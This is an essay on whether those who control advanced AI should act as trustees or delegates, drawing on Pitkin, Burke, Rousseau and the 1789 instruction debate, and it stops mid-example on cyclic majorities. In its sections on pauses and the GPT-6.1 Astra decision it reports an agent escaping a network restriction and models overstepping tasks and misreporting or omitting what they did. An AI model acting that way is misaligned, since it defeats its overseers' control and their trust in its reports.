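# Trustee and delegate models of representation applied to those who control advanced AI

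## Trustees, delegates and the people who control advanced AI

The trustee and delegate models are two answers from political theory to how a person who acts for others should decide. A trustee follows their own judgment of the common good, even against the wishes of the people they act for, while a delegate does what those people want or instruct. Theorists developed the models for legislators, but the same question arises wherever one party claims to decide on behalf of many. It now applies to the companies, boards and governments that control the most capable AI systems. Several of them claim to hold that control for the benefit of humanity, but what they judge best for humanity may not be what people want.

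### What it is to represent someone

The simplest definition of representing people is making them present again in a place where they are absent. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin gave that definition in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which is still a common starting point for the subject, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*. A member of parliament who votes on a hospital bill makes tens of thousands of absent constituents present in the chamber. The definition leaves open whether the member should vote for what those constituents say they want or for what would be good for them.

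Delegates act as subordinates or substitutes for those who sent them, a view scholars most often connect with James Madison, one of the framers of the US Constitution. Trustees act as free agents, following their own understanding of the best course. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that he would act this way. The word "trustee" comes from law, where it means someone who holds property for beneficiaries under the terms of a trust. Legal trustees are bound by those terms, while political trustees follow their own view of the common good. The difference matters for Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, because the members of its governing trust are trustees in the legal sense but may or may not decide like trustees in the political sense.

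Pitkin thought that both sides of the dispute were partly right. The represented, she wrote, "must be both present and not present". The representative has to act and not merely pass on messages, but the represented must in some sense be acting through the representative. She defined representing as promoting people's interest while responding to their wishes and regarding them as capable of action and judgment. Their wishes need not dictate every act, but they must be "potentially there and potentially relevant". Each pure model omits part of this definition. A trustee who never considers what people want may serve their interest well without being responsive to them, while a delegate who carries out any instruction is perfectly responsive but may do them real damage. Pitkin also held that serious conflict between representative and represented should not persist, though she accepted that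 it would sometimes arise.

Authorization is the act or procedure, such as an election, that gives someone the right to act for others before they make any decisions. Accountability comes after a decision, and the political theorist Jane Mansbridge separated two meanings of it: having to explain one's decisions to the represented, and being open to sanction by them. A legislator who has to explain a vote at a public meeting is accountable in the first sense, and one who can lose the next election over it is accountable in the second.

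Company directors have no such authorization from the public. The philosopher Wendy Salkin uses the term "informal representatives" for people who come to speak for a group that never chose them. They gain that status when an audience treats their words as the group's own or invites them to stand in for the group, but Salkin says this is not authorization. By her account, a company does not become humanity's representative just by claiming to act for humanity. But the claim raises the question of how the company should make decisions if the claim were valid, and the trustee and delegate models are answers to that question.

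### Who the AI stewards are

An AI steward is a person or body that controls advanced AI and, by its own account or someone else's, does so on behalf of other people. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic described its seven co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The mission is to benefit humanity through responsible AI.

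Anthropic's co-founders and its Long-Term Benefit Trust share control of the company. The co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of three of the seven directors. The trust, which has places for five people with no financial interest in the company, appoints and can remove the other four. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described this division on 19 November 2026, the day the company joined the stock market. The trust's members include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and, since October, the physicist Christopher Stubbs. They also advise the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. They cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and would have to work through the directors they appoint,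 according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* The board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* named its two members as Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

It is harder to find out who at Anthropic decides whether a particular model goes on sale. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate to defer to the board on such questions. He also called the selection of the trust's five members "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". People who choose a political trustee take the same gamble, looking for character and judgment because they will not give instructions afterwards.

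OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a clearer chain of authority. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit devoted to making AI benefit all of humanity, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all of its directors. For an ordinary release, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designee then decides whether the model is safe enough. Above them, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

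One member of that committee, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He thought outsiders should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

Formal powers of this kind have failed before. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return, and four days later he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The new arrangement also has a weakness, since many of the foundation's directors sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thought it would be hard for them "not to be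 dazzled by the potential for profits".

Both companies are public benefit corporations, so the law requires their directors to consider the interests of society as well as those of shareholders. The directors decide how to weigh those interests, as The Conversation pointed out in *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. This leaves them much room to act as trustees in the political sense, and the law gives the public no way to instruct them.

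Governments are AI stewards too, through legislation and through bargains with the companies. For example, the committee's power to halt a release at OpenAI appears in a memorandum that the company signed with California's attorney general in October 2025, when it needed the state not to object to its restructuring. An elected government, unlike a company, has authorization from its own citizens, but it has none from the citizens of other countries, who will live with the same models. International bodies to control advanced AI have so far only been proposed. Member states would presumably authorize them, which would put these bodies a step further from the people they acted for.

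### What they decide

Stewards make at least four kinds of decision: whether to release a model, whether to pause work on one, who can use which of its abilities, and what values to train into it.

Access decisions are frequent and get little attention. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organizations in September 2026 and kept the strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In November, OpenAI tightened the default restrictions on such abilities for the next models in the line, acknowledging that this would hinder some legitimate security research, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The company decided that making other people safer was worth this loss to honest researchers.

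Pauses are rarer. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training that was supposed to work offline bypassed a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run about two and a half hours after its monitoring system's alert. It then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models, as Mint reported in *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It resumed training only shortly before mid-November, after cutting the models off from the internet.

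The values are the least visible of the four. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, has a section titled "Alignment Values Training". A choice made at that stage affects everyone who uses the model, wherever they live and whether or not they would have made the same choice.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

The clearest recent example of a release decision is OpenAI's choice to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it announced on 28 September 2026. It had planned to release the model in October in ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, where it would handle more complex work with less human help. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and in some cases did not accurately disclose what it had done. It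 also sometimes turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe.

The same model was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI had to decide whether to accept a model that was more useful but also more likely to overstep.

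Jain explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had set the bar, run the tests, read the results and made the decision. Jain cited no public survey or government order. In form, OpenAI acted as a trustee, but the decision doesn't show how it would treat a public that disagreed, because nobody knows what the public wanted.

On 17 November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier model, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The successor had similar faults. According to OpenAI's own safety document, GPT-6.2 Astra and its lighter companion, Sol, more often left out the obstacles they had met when they reported on their work. In early tests they were also worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get round their rules. Infobae reported that OpenAI adjusted the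 limits at which the models refuse requests and said it was looking into the omissions.

GPT-6.2 may well report much more accurately than GPT-6.1. But inaccurate reporting helped to stop one release and did not stop the next, so the decision cannot have depended only on whether the fault was present. Somebody at OpenAI had to judge how much inaccuracy was tolerable in exchange for what the model could do. Test results can inform that judgment but not settle it, and people outside the company could reasonably have judged differently.

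### A hypothetical release

The trustee and delegate models can lead to different decisions. Suppose a company has finished a new AI model, and tests that the board has good reason to trust indicate that it is safe enough to release. A careful survey across many countries finds that 60% of people want the release delayed. No law settles the matter, and the board has the power to release the model or delay it.

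A pure trustee on that board who judges that release would serve the common good goes ahead with it. The trustee may read the survey closely, because widespread distrust could make a release less beneficial than the tests alone suggest. But the survey is evidence and doesn't bind the trustee, who still releases if their judgment is the same after reading it.

A pure delegate delays, even if convinced that the 60% are wrong and that people will go without something valuable in the meantime. The delegate can publish the test results and hope they change some minds, but has to wait until they do.

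In the reverse case, the tests indicate that the model is not safe enough, and 60% of people want it released at once, perhaps because they expect it to help with medical research. Here the trustee withholds the model and the delegate releases it. Anyone who sided with the delegate in the first case because delay seemed careful can't do so here for the same reason, since the delegate is releasing a model that failed its tests. Neither approach to representation is therefore always the cautious one. An unnecessary delay is also easier to correct than a bad release, because a board can end the delay whenever it likes but may have no way to undo the harm from the release.

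The trustee and delegate models also both assume that the board is deciding for other people, but a real board has interests of its own. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In the first case, the trustee would release the model and the company would earn revenue from it, so an outsider who sees only the release cannot tell whether the directors judged it to be good for the public or good for the company. The reverse case is more revealing because the trustee would withhold the model and the company would lose sales. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra resembles the reverse case, but without the survey. It is some evidence that a company can put its judgment about safety ahead of its commercial interest, though fairly weak, since a model that misreports its own work is also a poor product to sell.

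## Burke's argument that a representative owes voters his judgment

Edmund Burke gave the best-known defence of what scholars now call the trustee model in a speech on 3 November 1774, just after he won a seat in the House of Commons for Bristol. Without using the word "trustee", he argued against binding instructions, which are orders from voters that a representative must obey or lose office. Each of his reasons depends on a belief about Parliament, and much of what he believed about Parliament is not true of a company that controls advanced AI.

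### The Bristol election

Bristol was then Britain's second city and port, and its electorate of about 5,000 was the third largest in the kingdom, according to Underdown's *Bristol and Burke*. For the previous nine years Burke had sat for Wendover, where the voters were tenants of one landowner, Lord Verney, and voted as he told them. Verney largely shared Burke's politics, so Burke had seldom had to choose between his own opinion and Verney's.

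A group of Bristol radicals had tried to instruct the city's two previous members to vote for parliamentary reform. Dissatisfied with the members' response, they soon adopted the merchant Henry Cruger as their own candidate. Underdown records that Cruger came first in the poll with 3,565 votes. Burke took the second seat with 2,707, only 251 more than the next candidate. In his speech of thanks, Cruger told the crowd that electors had a right to instruct their members and that he would feel bound to follow their directions, but Burke spoke after him and disagreed.

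### The argument against instructions

In his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, Burke said that a representative has duties to voters. Their wishes should have "great weight" with him and their opinions "high respect". He should live in close and open communication with them and always put their interest before his own. But he should not give up his judgment or his conscience to them or to anyone else, because these came from God rather than from the voters or the law. Burke came closest to calling himself a trustee when he described them as "a trust from Providence, for the abuse of which he is deeply answerable".

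Cruger thought that a member's will should be subject to the will of the voters. Burke agreed that if government were a matter of will, the voters' will "without question, ought to be superior". But he argued that government is a matter of reason and judgment "and not of inclination". Unlike an inclination, a judgment can be mistaken. A town may simply prefer a park to a market, but if it expects a new duty on corn to make bread cheaper, it is probably wrong.

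Burke argued that if government is a matter of reason, decisions should come after discussion and be made by the people who hear the arguments. Voters who send an order before the debate have decided without hearing it. Instructions also separate the people who deliberate from the people who decide, and the people deciding might be "three hundred miles distant from those who hear the arguments".

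This part of the argument proves less than Burke wanted, because it counts only against orders that voters issue in advance and never revise. It doesn't count against instructions that voters send after following the debate, or instructions to vote one way unless new evidence comes up. Neither was practical in 1774, when news travelled by coach. Today voters can watch a debate as it happens, but they still lack time, and a member who has spent months on a bill will usually understand it better than someone who has spent an evening on it.

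Burke's remaining premise was that Parliament serves the good of the whole nation. He called it an assembly "of one nation, with one interest, that of the whole", unlike a meeting of ambassadors, who have to follow instructions because their job is to press their own side's case against the others. Once Bristol had chosen its member, he was a member of Parliament and not of Bristol. If the city wanted something plainly against the good of the rest of the country, he should do no more to bring it about than any other member would. So orders from Bristol could not bind him. Burke added that such orders had no basis in British law, though voters in some of the American colonies regularly issued them.

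Burke's argument depends heavily on his claim that the nation has one interest, which is also the hardest part to believe. If there is one interest, finding it is a matter of judgment, and an able member from anywhere can do it. But if Bristol's merchants gain only when Irish merchants lose, there may be no single interest to find, and somebody has to decide which group gives way. Burke partly admitted this later in the same speech, when he called the nation's interests "various, multiform, and intricate" and said that members had to compare them and reconcile them if possible. Comparing interests takes judgment, but it also requires deciding how much each one should count, and two well-informed people can disagree about that without either being mistaken.

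### Six years as member for Bristol

Burke was willing to do what his constituents asked when he saw no harm in it, but he came into conflict with them when he thought they were wrong. Early in the new Parliament, six merchants wanted him to change a clause that put a heavy duty on imported maize. He got an amending act passed, and they thanked him in a public letter, Underdown writes.

Irish trade was the first serious dispute. Burke voted to relax some of the laws limiting Irish exports. Bristol's merchants saw Ireland's gain as their loss and wrote to protest, as the editor Francis Canavan explains in his foreword to Burke's *Miscellaneous Writings* (1990). Burke answered that trade benefits both sides. Parliament weakened the first concessions, and the next year the government dropped an attempt to improve them after some popular opposition. The Irish then raised 40,000 armed men without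 the Crown's permission and cut off commerce with Britain, and Parliament granted nearly everything it had refused.

On 6 September 1780, with an election coming, Burke defended himself to a meeting at Bristol's Guildhall. "I did not obey your instructions," he said, in a speech printed in *The Works of the Right Honourable Edmund Burke, Vol. 02*. He said he had "maintained your interest, against your opinions", and that the opinions he had to look to were "such opinions as you and I must have five years hence".

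That last remark adds to the speech of 1774 a way for voters to check a trustee's judgment. A representative who overrides them is predicting that they will come to agree, and they can see later whether they did. On Ireland, Burke could point out that events had already supported him. But the test doesn't help voters who must decide today whether to trust a representative, and his decision may change what they think by the time the five years are up.

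Burke defended Catholic relief on different grounds from those he gave on Irish trade. In 1778 Parliament had removed some of the legal penalties on Catholics, and in June 1780 anti-Catholic crowds rioted in London for days. Some people in Bristol who had nothing against the act itself thought Parliament should have consulted public opinion before passing it. Burke replied that agitators had stirred up much of the hatred, but that a calmer and wider dislike would not have changed his vote, because neither he nor the public could turn wrong into right. He said he would humour people in almost anything harmless, but "I never will act the tyrant for their amusement". He was claiming that the majority had no right to what it wanted, because other people would suffer for it. Someone can accept that claim and reject the one he made on Irish trade, that he understood Bristol's interest better than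 Bristol did, or the other way round.

Burke did partly defer to his voters in a dispute about debtors, and doing so also harmed people who were not part of the argument. Under the law of the time, a creditor could keep a debtor who had no money in prison for life. Burke supported a bill to change this, but Bristol petitioned against it. Out of respect for the petition, he asked the bill's sponsor to postpone it for a week. The Speaker fell ill, the week became a fortnight, and then the riots pushed all such business out of the House, so the bill was lost. Burke told the meeting that he could not regret this enough if even one man had spent an extra year in prison because of him.

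In 1774 Burke said that a representative should be in the closest communication with his constituents, but he visited Bristol in only two of his six years as its member. He lived a hundred miles away and was tired at the end of each session. He also admitted that during the American war, which he opposed and much of the city had come to support, he "could not bring [his] mind to see" his constituents. So he stayed away when he and the voters disagreed most, which was when they most needed an explanation.

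The Guildhall meeting thanked him and asked him to stand again. Burke canvassed part of the city, concluded that he would lose, and withdrew on 9 September. He compared himself to a tenant handing back an estate undamaged at the end of his lease. Although he had always denied that voters could tell him how to vote, he never disputed that they could remove him. Giving up the seat harmed him less than it would have harmed most people, because his independence from the voters rested partly on having a patron. His party leader, Lord Rockingham, found him a safe seat, which he kept until he retired in 1794.

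### Virtual representation

Most of the people Burke said Parliament served could not vote. Even in the 1790s, fewer than one Briton in twenty could. The usual explanation of how Parliament represented the rest was virtual representation, which means being represented by someone you did not help choose but who shares your interests and feelings. Manchester, for example, had no members of its own, but its traders might hope that members from other trading towns would look after them.

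Burke discussed virtual representation in *A Letter to Sir Hercules Langrishe on the Catholics of Ireland*, dated 3 January 1792. He thought it could be even better than elected representation, because voters sometimes choose badly while shared interests and feelings rarely mislead. But he did not think it could last long, or be relied on, without some elected representation underneath it. He thought the member had to have some relation to the people he spoke for.

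Langrishe, a member of the Irish House of Commons, held that Catholics should enjoy everything under the state but should not be part of it. Catholics were most of Ireland's people, and the law had denied them the vote since 1728. Burke answered that they had no actual representation and, if anything, even less virtual representation. He said they lived under "power unlimited", in the hands of a hostile class. Gentle treatment would not change this, he argued, because mild absolute masters are "masters still".

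He also described how losing the vote harmed Catholics in other ways. Candidates had no reason to love, respect or fear people who could not vote for them. In the 1760s, the authorities treated disturbances among the poor as a conspiracy against the state so that they could cast suspicion on respectable Catholics as well. After 1768, when a new law required a general election at least every eight years, some landlords refused to let land to Catholics. They did not need to hate Catholics to do this, since a tenant without a vote was no use to them at the polls.

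Burke proposed a modest remedy, which was for Ireland to gradually extend the vote to Catholics with some property. He thought this would change hardly any election results but would still remove a stigma and give Catholics some protection. By this reasoning, people need some influence over those who govern them, even if it is too weak to give them control.

According to *The Avatars of Virtual Representation* (Parvu, 2010), later theorists have kept the basic idea of representation without an election but dropped Burke's belief in fixed national interests and in a natural aristocracy to look after them. Without those beliefs, it is much harder for an unelected person to show that they represent anyone. They have to show that they share the interests and feelings of the people concerned, because claiming to know the objective interest of the whole is no longer enough.

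### The East India Company

Burke discussed private power most fully in a speech on 1 December 1783, supporting a bill by the minister Charles James Fox to take the government of British India away from the East India Company. The Company was a trading corporation, but by Burke's figures it also collected seven million pounds a year in revenue, commanded an army of 60,000 and governed about thirty million people, none of whom had chosen it. Canavan notes that Burke had once defended the Company's charter against government control, but by 1783 he had changed his mind.

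Burke began by fully acknowledging the Company's legal rights, which it held by royal charter and act of Parliament and had paid for. But he refused to call these rights the rights of men because, he said, the Company's charter created power and established a monopoly, whereas Magna Carta limited power and broke up monopoly.

Burke argued that nobody has a natural right to rule others. Because political power is artificial and takes away from human equality, he said, its holders must use it ultimately for the benefit of the people under it, and the same was true of privileges that shut others out. Both were therefore held in trust, and anyone who holds a trust must, by its nature, be "rendered accountable" for it. The trust could end altogether if the holder used the power for other purposes. The Company had to answer to Parliament because its power came from Parliament, which he said had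 sold its authority but "not our control".

Burke's 1783 argument that anyone who holds power over others must answer for its use is consistent with what he told the voters of Bristol in 1774. He was telling them how a representative should make decisions, and a person can be free to decide and still have to answer for the decision. But Burke proposed that the Company answer to Parliament, not to Indians. No Indian had elected Parliament, and it had its own interest in Indian revenue.

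Even so, Burke was slow to take power away. He would not call merchants unfit to govern, because he had known merchants with the abilities of great statesmen and statesmen with the minds of pedlars. He set four conditions for interfering with the Company's charter: the abuse had to harm something important, it had to be great, it had to be habitual, and the Company as it stood had to be incapable of curing it. He thought the Company met all four. He claimed that it had broken every treaty it made in India and had sold one prince after another for money. Canavan says it is still disputed whether Burke was fair to the Company. The House of Lords rejected the bill later that month.

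In his *Speech in Commons on India*, Burke also complained that the people the Company sent out were very young, governed "without sympathy with the natives", and mixed with Indians only as much as they needed to make a quick fortune. They lacked the shared interests and feelings that he would later require of a virtual representative.

Unlike the East India Company, AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have no army, collect no taxes and bought no legal monopoly from a legislature, and people can refuse to buy what they sell. Burke's argument was about political power and exclusive privilege, and it doesn't make every business a trust for its customers. It applies to an AI company only so far as the company's decisions affect people who cannot avoid them, as when the sale of a new model makes a hospital's computers easier to attack. But a company that says it holds its technology for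 humanity already accepts Burke's premise that it should use its power for other people's benefit. Burke concluded from this premise that whoever holds such power must answer for how they use it.

The four conditions are a worse fit. They would protect an AI company from a government that wanted to seize it after one mistake, which is probably a good thing. But they also require great and repeated abuse before anyone takes the power away, and Burke spoke of twenty years of suffering in India before Parliament considered his remedy. An AI model could do lasting harm on its first release by helping someone cause a disaster. The duty to give an account would still apply before the four conditions were met, because Burke thought it came with the power from the start.

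### Judgment and will in decisions about AI

Burke's concession about will matters more for AI than it did in 1774. Whether a model will stay within its authorized tasks is a matter of judgment, because the question has a right answer and people who have run the tests are more likely to find it. Whether people want a future in which AI does most paid work is largely a matter of will. Experts can predict what such a future would be like, but tests can't show whether people ought to want it, and a company director's preference counts for no more than a bus driver's. By Burke's own rule, the public should prevail on questions of will.

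Burke treated all legislation as a matter of judgment, not will, so he never had to say what happens when a decision involves both. Most decisions about releasing an AI model involve both. For example, how often GPT-6.2 Astra left obstacles out of its reports was a question of judgment, but how much of that to tolerate was partly a question of will.

In the earlier hypothetical release, 60% of people surveyed wanted a delay. Suppose they want it because they think the model will give dangerous medical advice, and sound tests show that it won't. A steward who follows Burke can release the model and expect most of them to agree with the decision within five years. Now suppose they want the delay so that schools and employers have time to adjust. The tests don't address that reason, so a steward who released the model would be overriding their preference with its own. Both groups would answer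 a question about whether to delay in the same way, so a steward who wanted to treat them differently would have to ask for their reasons.

The steward decides which questions count as technical, and it also gets to answer those questions, so it has a reason to put as many as possible in that category. Some proposals would give the choice of ends to one body and the choice of means to another, which would at least stop the steward from classifying the questions itself.

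### Burke for and against an AI steward

A defender of AI stewards can use much of Burke's argument. The people at a company who decide on a release have seen test results that the public has not, and a public that orders a release or a delay without seeing them is deciding before the discussion. By the same argument, a director elected by shareholders is not their ambassador, any more than Burke was Bristol's, and should not vote for a release just because they want one. If a majority wanted to use AI to persecute a minority, the steward could refuse for the same reason that Burke supported Catholic relief. Virtual representation also has some force here, because the directors of an AI company would not escape a disaster that killed everyone else, and so share the public's interest in preventing one.

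The public and the people who control advanced AI have different interests in who gets the money. Burke told voters that a representative must put their interest before his own, but a director who owns shares has a reason to put his own first when a release would be profitable and risky. The members of Anthropic's trust have no financial interest in the company, which helps, but they share control with founders who do.

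A company board also differs from the assembly Burke had in mind. In the Commons he had to argue with a government whose majority was usually more than a hundred, and Bristol's other MP was a colleague he could hardly work with. He could not dismiss any of them, whereas staff who argue against a release inside an AI company work for the people they are arguing with. A company may therefore hear fewer objections to releasing its model than a parliament would, even if it knows far more about the model than the public does.

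While Burke's voters were far from the arguments because of bad roads, people today don't hear the arguments about a new model largely because its developer keeps many of the results and most of the discussion to itself. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a full account of how a model carries out cyberattacks would help attackers. But a company that withholds evidence it could safely publish can't fairly object that the public hasn't heard the arguments.

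The most important difference is that Bristol elected Burke, and the law required another election within seven years. The people affected by an AI company never chose it and have no scheduled chance to dismiss it. That makes the company more like the East India Company than like the member for Bristol, so Burke's 1783 speech on the East India Company should take priority over his 1774 speech to Bristol's voters. An AI steward can't claim Burke's freedom of judgment on questions of will, and can claim it on technical questions only if it answers to somebody who can examine its decisions and take its power away.

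In 1783 Burke argued that the East India Company should be accountable to Parliament. The nearest equivalent to Parliament for an American AI company is the US government or the government of the state where it operates, and voters there have some influence over those governments. People in other countries are in much the same position as Indians were in 1783. They have to hope that a foreign legislature they can't vote for will take up their case.

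## The case for binding instructions, and whether humanity could issue them

People who can only hope that a foreign legislature will take up their case have no say in what happens to them, even if the legislature treats them well. Defenders of the delegate model object to this lack of authority more than to any particular bad decision. They hold that people have authority over what others do in their name, and that a representative who is free to ignore their wishes has taken that authority from them and in effect rules them. Binding instructions leave the authority with the people, because the representative can only carry out what they have decided.

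The delegate's argument doesn't require the people to be wise. A patient may refuse an operation that every surgeon recommends, even though the surgeons know more than she does. But the patient is deciding about her own body, while a majority that instructs a representative is also deciding for the people it outvoted. The argument gives the majority a claim against its representative but no right to persecute anyone, which was Burke's point about Catholic relief.

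### Rousseau's deputies

Jean-Jacques Rousseau gave an extreme version of the argument in *The Social Contract* (1762). In the chapter *Deputies or Representatives*, he argued that sovereignty lies in the general will, roughly what citizens together want for the common good, and that no one can represent a will. Either the deputy wants what the people want or he wants something else, and "there is no intermediate possibility". He concluded that any law the people have not ratified in person is void. The English thought they were free, he wrote, but they were free only while electing members of Parliament and were slaves afterwards.

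In the English translation, Rousseau calls deputies the people's "stewards", who "can carry through no definitive acts". Anthropic's stock market filing used the same word for the company's co-founders, though they have considerable power to act. Rousseau's restriction on deputies applied only to lawmaking. Applying the law was executive work, which he thought the people could and should leave to representatives. By his reasoning, a ban on releasing models that can design a dangerous virus would be a law, so the people would have to decide on it. Testing whether a particular model can design one would be executive work, which a company or an agency could do.

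About a decade later, in *Considerations on the Government of Poland*, Rousseau accepted that a large country has to use deputies and looked for a way to keep them obedient. Polish nobles met in local assemblies, called dietines, to choose deputies to the national parliament, the diet. Rousseau wanted a committee of each dietine to draft instructions, which the nobles would debate and approve before the dietine ended. The dietine would keep a signed copy. When the deputy returned, he would account for his conduct at a special session, which could bar him from standing again.

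His main reason was corruption. He thought that a whole people was easy to deceive but impossible to corrupt, and that the reverse was true of representatives. Because corruption, unlike error, can't be corrected by learning the truth, he proposed to restrain representatives with frequent elections and strict instructions. This is a better argument against AI stewards than the claim that the public knows best, because directors who have seen a model's tests are hard to deceive about it but may own shares in the company.

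Under Rousseau's scheme, the dietines could punish deputies who broke their instructions, and even "cut off their heads", but only after the deputies had acted, and the law they had passed still stood. The next diet could repeal a bad law, whereas punishing a company's directors would not undo the damage from a bad release.

The instructions would also have come only from nobles. Rousseau told them that their serfs were "men like you", but he wanted the nobles to prepare the serfs for liberty before freeing them. Until then, most people living under Polish law would have had no part in instructing the deputies who made it.

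### The proposal of 1789

The Anti-Federalists, who opposed the US Constitution drafted in 1787, worried about representatives whom nobody could control. Luther Martin, who had attended the convention that drafted it, complained that senators would be "totally and absolutely independent of their States" for six years (reprinted in The Founders' Constitution). *Federal Farmer 11*, an essay by a pseudonymous opponent, called for states to have the power to recall their senators.

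The essay now known as *Antifederalist No. 53* proposes a more careful rule, under which representatives obey their instructions where they have them and use their own judgment where they don't. They may still tell the assembly that they privately disagree. The essay allows one exception, for something "unforeseen and unknown by us" that the representative knows would change the voters' minds and that would make obedience highly imprudent.

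On 15 August 1789, Thomas Tucker of South Carolina moved to add a right of the people "to instruct their Representatives" to the draft of what became the First Amendment. He had told the House that Virginia and North Carolina had both recommended such a right, according to Teaching American History's *Debates over the Bill of Rights in the First Congress*. Most of the members who spoke opposed him, as the *Debate in House of Representatives* records.

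Thomas Hartley of Pennsylvania thought that people resorted to instructions when passions were high, and that instructions usually served a party. He doubted that a single district could know the interests of the whole Union better than an assembly from every part of it. If every member arrived with different orders, the House might find no measure that a majority was free to support. Voters who disliked what their member had done could replace him within two years.

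John Page of Virginia replied that the laws of a democracy should match public sentiment and that instructions expressed it best. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts said it was absurd to call the people sovereign and deny that they could instruct their representatives. But even Gerry didn't think the amendment would bind anyone. A member could ignore his instructions, and the voters could then refuse to re-elect him. Meanwhile, the House would learn from people outside it, who might know more than its members.

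Despite his association with the delegate model, James Madison argued against its strictest form. He said that freedom of speech and the right to petition already covered Tucker's amendment if it meant only that people could tell their representatives what they wanted. If it meant that representatives had to obey, he said it was untrue, because a member could not rightly follow an order to violate the Constitution, and his vote would count even if he disobeyed. The House rejected the motion.

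Jeremiah Wadsworth of Connecticut said he had known representatives who disobeyed their instructions and won re-election, while those who obeyed against their own convictions "have ever after been despised for it". These were one politician's recollections and he named nobody, but they suggest that voters may issue an order and later be glad that someone refused it. Voters still needed the power to dismiss a representative in case they disapproved of his refusal. The public has no such vote on an AI company, so an instruction that the company was free to ignore would have little more force than a petition.

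### The imperative mandate in practice

Binding instructions, also called the imperative mandate, go back to the Middle Ages. The French National Assembly disregarded them in 1789, and the constitution of 1791 prohibited them because each deputy represented the whole nation rather than the department that elected him. Revolutionary assemblies in Paris briefly revived the practice in 1793. The Paris Commune adopted it in 1871, and the Zapatista rebels did so more recently in the parts of Mexico they governed. A neighbourhood or a village can meet to draft an order and question its delegate afterwards, which is much harder for a country.

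Most representative democracies now leave members free once elected, and many forbid binding instructions. The French reason is still the usual one, but there are others. Members often have to bargain, and Samuel Livermore of New Hampshire told the House in 1789 that it might be "absolutely necessary" to sacrifice instructions in mutual concessions. Countries that want different things from AI need to bargain at least as much. A free mandate also protects members from organized groups that try to give them orders. In 1974, British trade unions summoned some MPs who belonged to the unions to explain a vote, and later sent a letter of apology to settle a complaint of intimidation.

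### Who would give the order

Theodore Sedgwick of Massachusetts asked in 1789 how anyone could find out what the majority wanted in a state as large as his. The difficulty is much greater for humanity, which has no assembly, electoral roll or agreed way of counting votes, so an AI company that wanted to obey humanity would have no one to take instructions from. Some companies have asked members of the public how their models should behave, but the companies decided whom to ask and what to do with the answers.

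The delegate can reply that existing national parliaments could issue the instructions, but Madison's objection to instructions from districts applies to them too. He did not believe that "the inhabitants of any district can speak the voice of the people", and on a matter that affects everyone, a country is in the same position as a district. Suppose the US Congress orders a company to release a model while the European and Indian parliaments order it to wait. If the model affected only its users, the company could respect all three orders by selling it only in America. But if the model made cyberattacks easier, Europeans and Indians would suffer from a release that their parliaments had voted against.

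Governments would therefore need a rule for combining their votes. One vote per country would give Tuvalu as much weight as India. Votes in proportion to population would give India and China together about a third of the votes, though China's government doesn't face competitive elections. A company could obey whichever parliament was strictest, but that would give every country a veto. Poland's liberum veto similarly allowed a single deputy to break up the diet, and Rousseau wanted the Poles to abolish or modify it.

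These rules matter little when nearly all the parliaments agree. They would probably all forbid a company from helping terrorists make a virus, and the company could obey that order without knowing how much each vote counted. Parliaments are much less likely to agree about how fast AI should develop, which is where a steward most needs to know what people want.

### Majorities that contradict themselves

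Even a world assembly with fair voting rules could issue an instruction that nobody can follow. Suppose it has to choose whether to release, delay or ban a model, and its voters fall into three equal groups.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Release | Delay | Ban |
| B | Delay | Ban | Release |
| C | Ban | Release | Delay |

Group A thinks the model is useful. Group B wants more tests and would rather never have the model than have it now. Group C wants a ban, but it thinks a delay would only give the company time to build something stronger and would prefer people to discover the faults of this model while it is still fairly weak.

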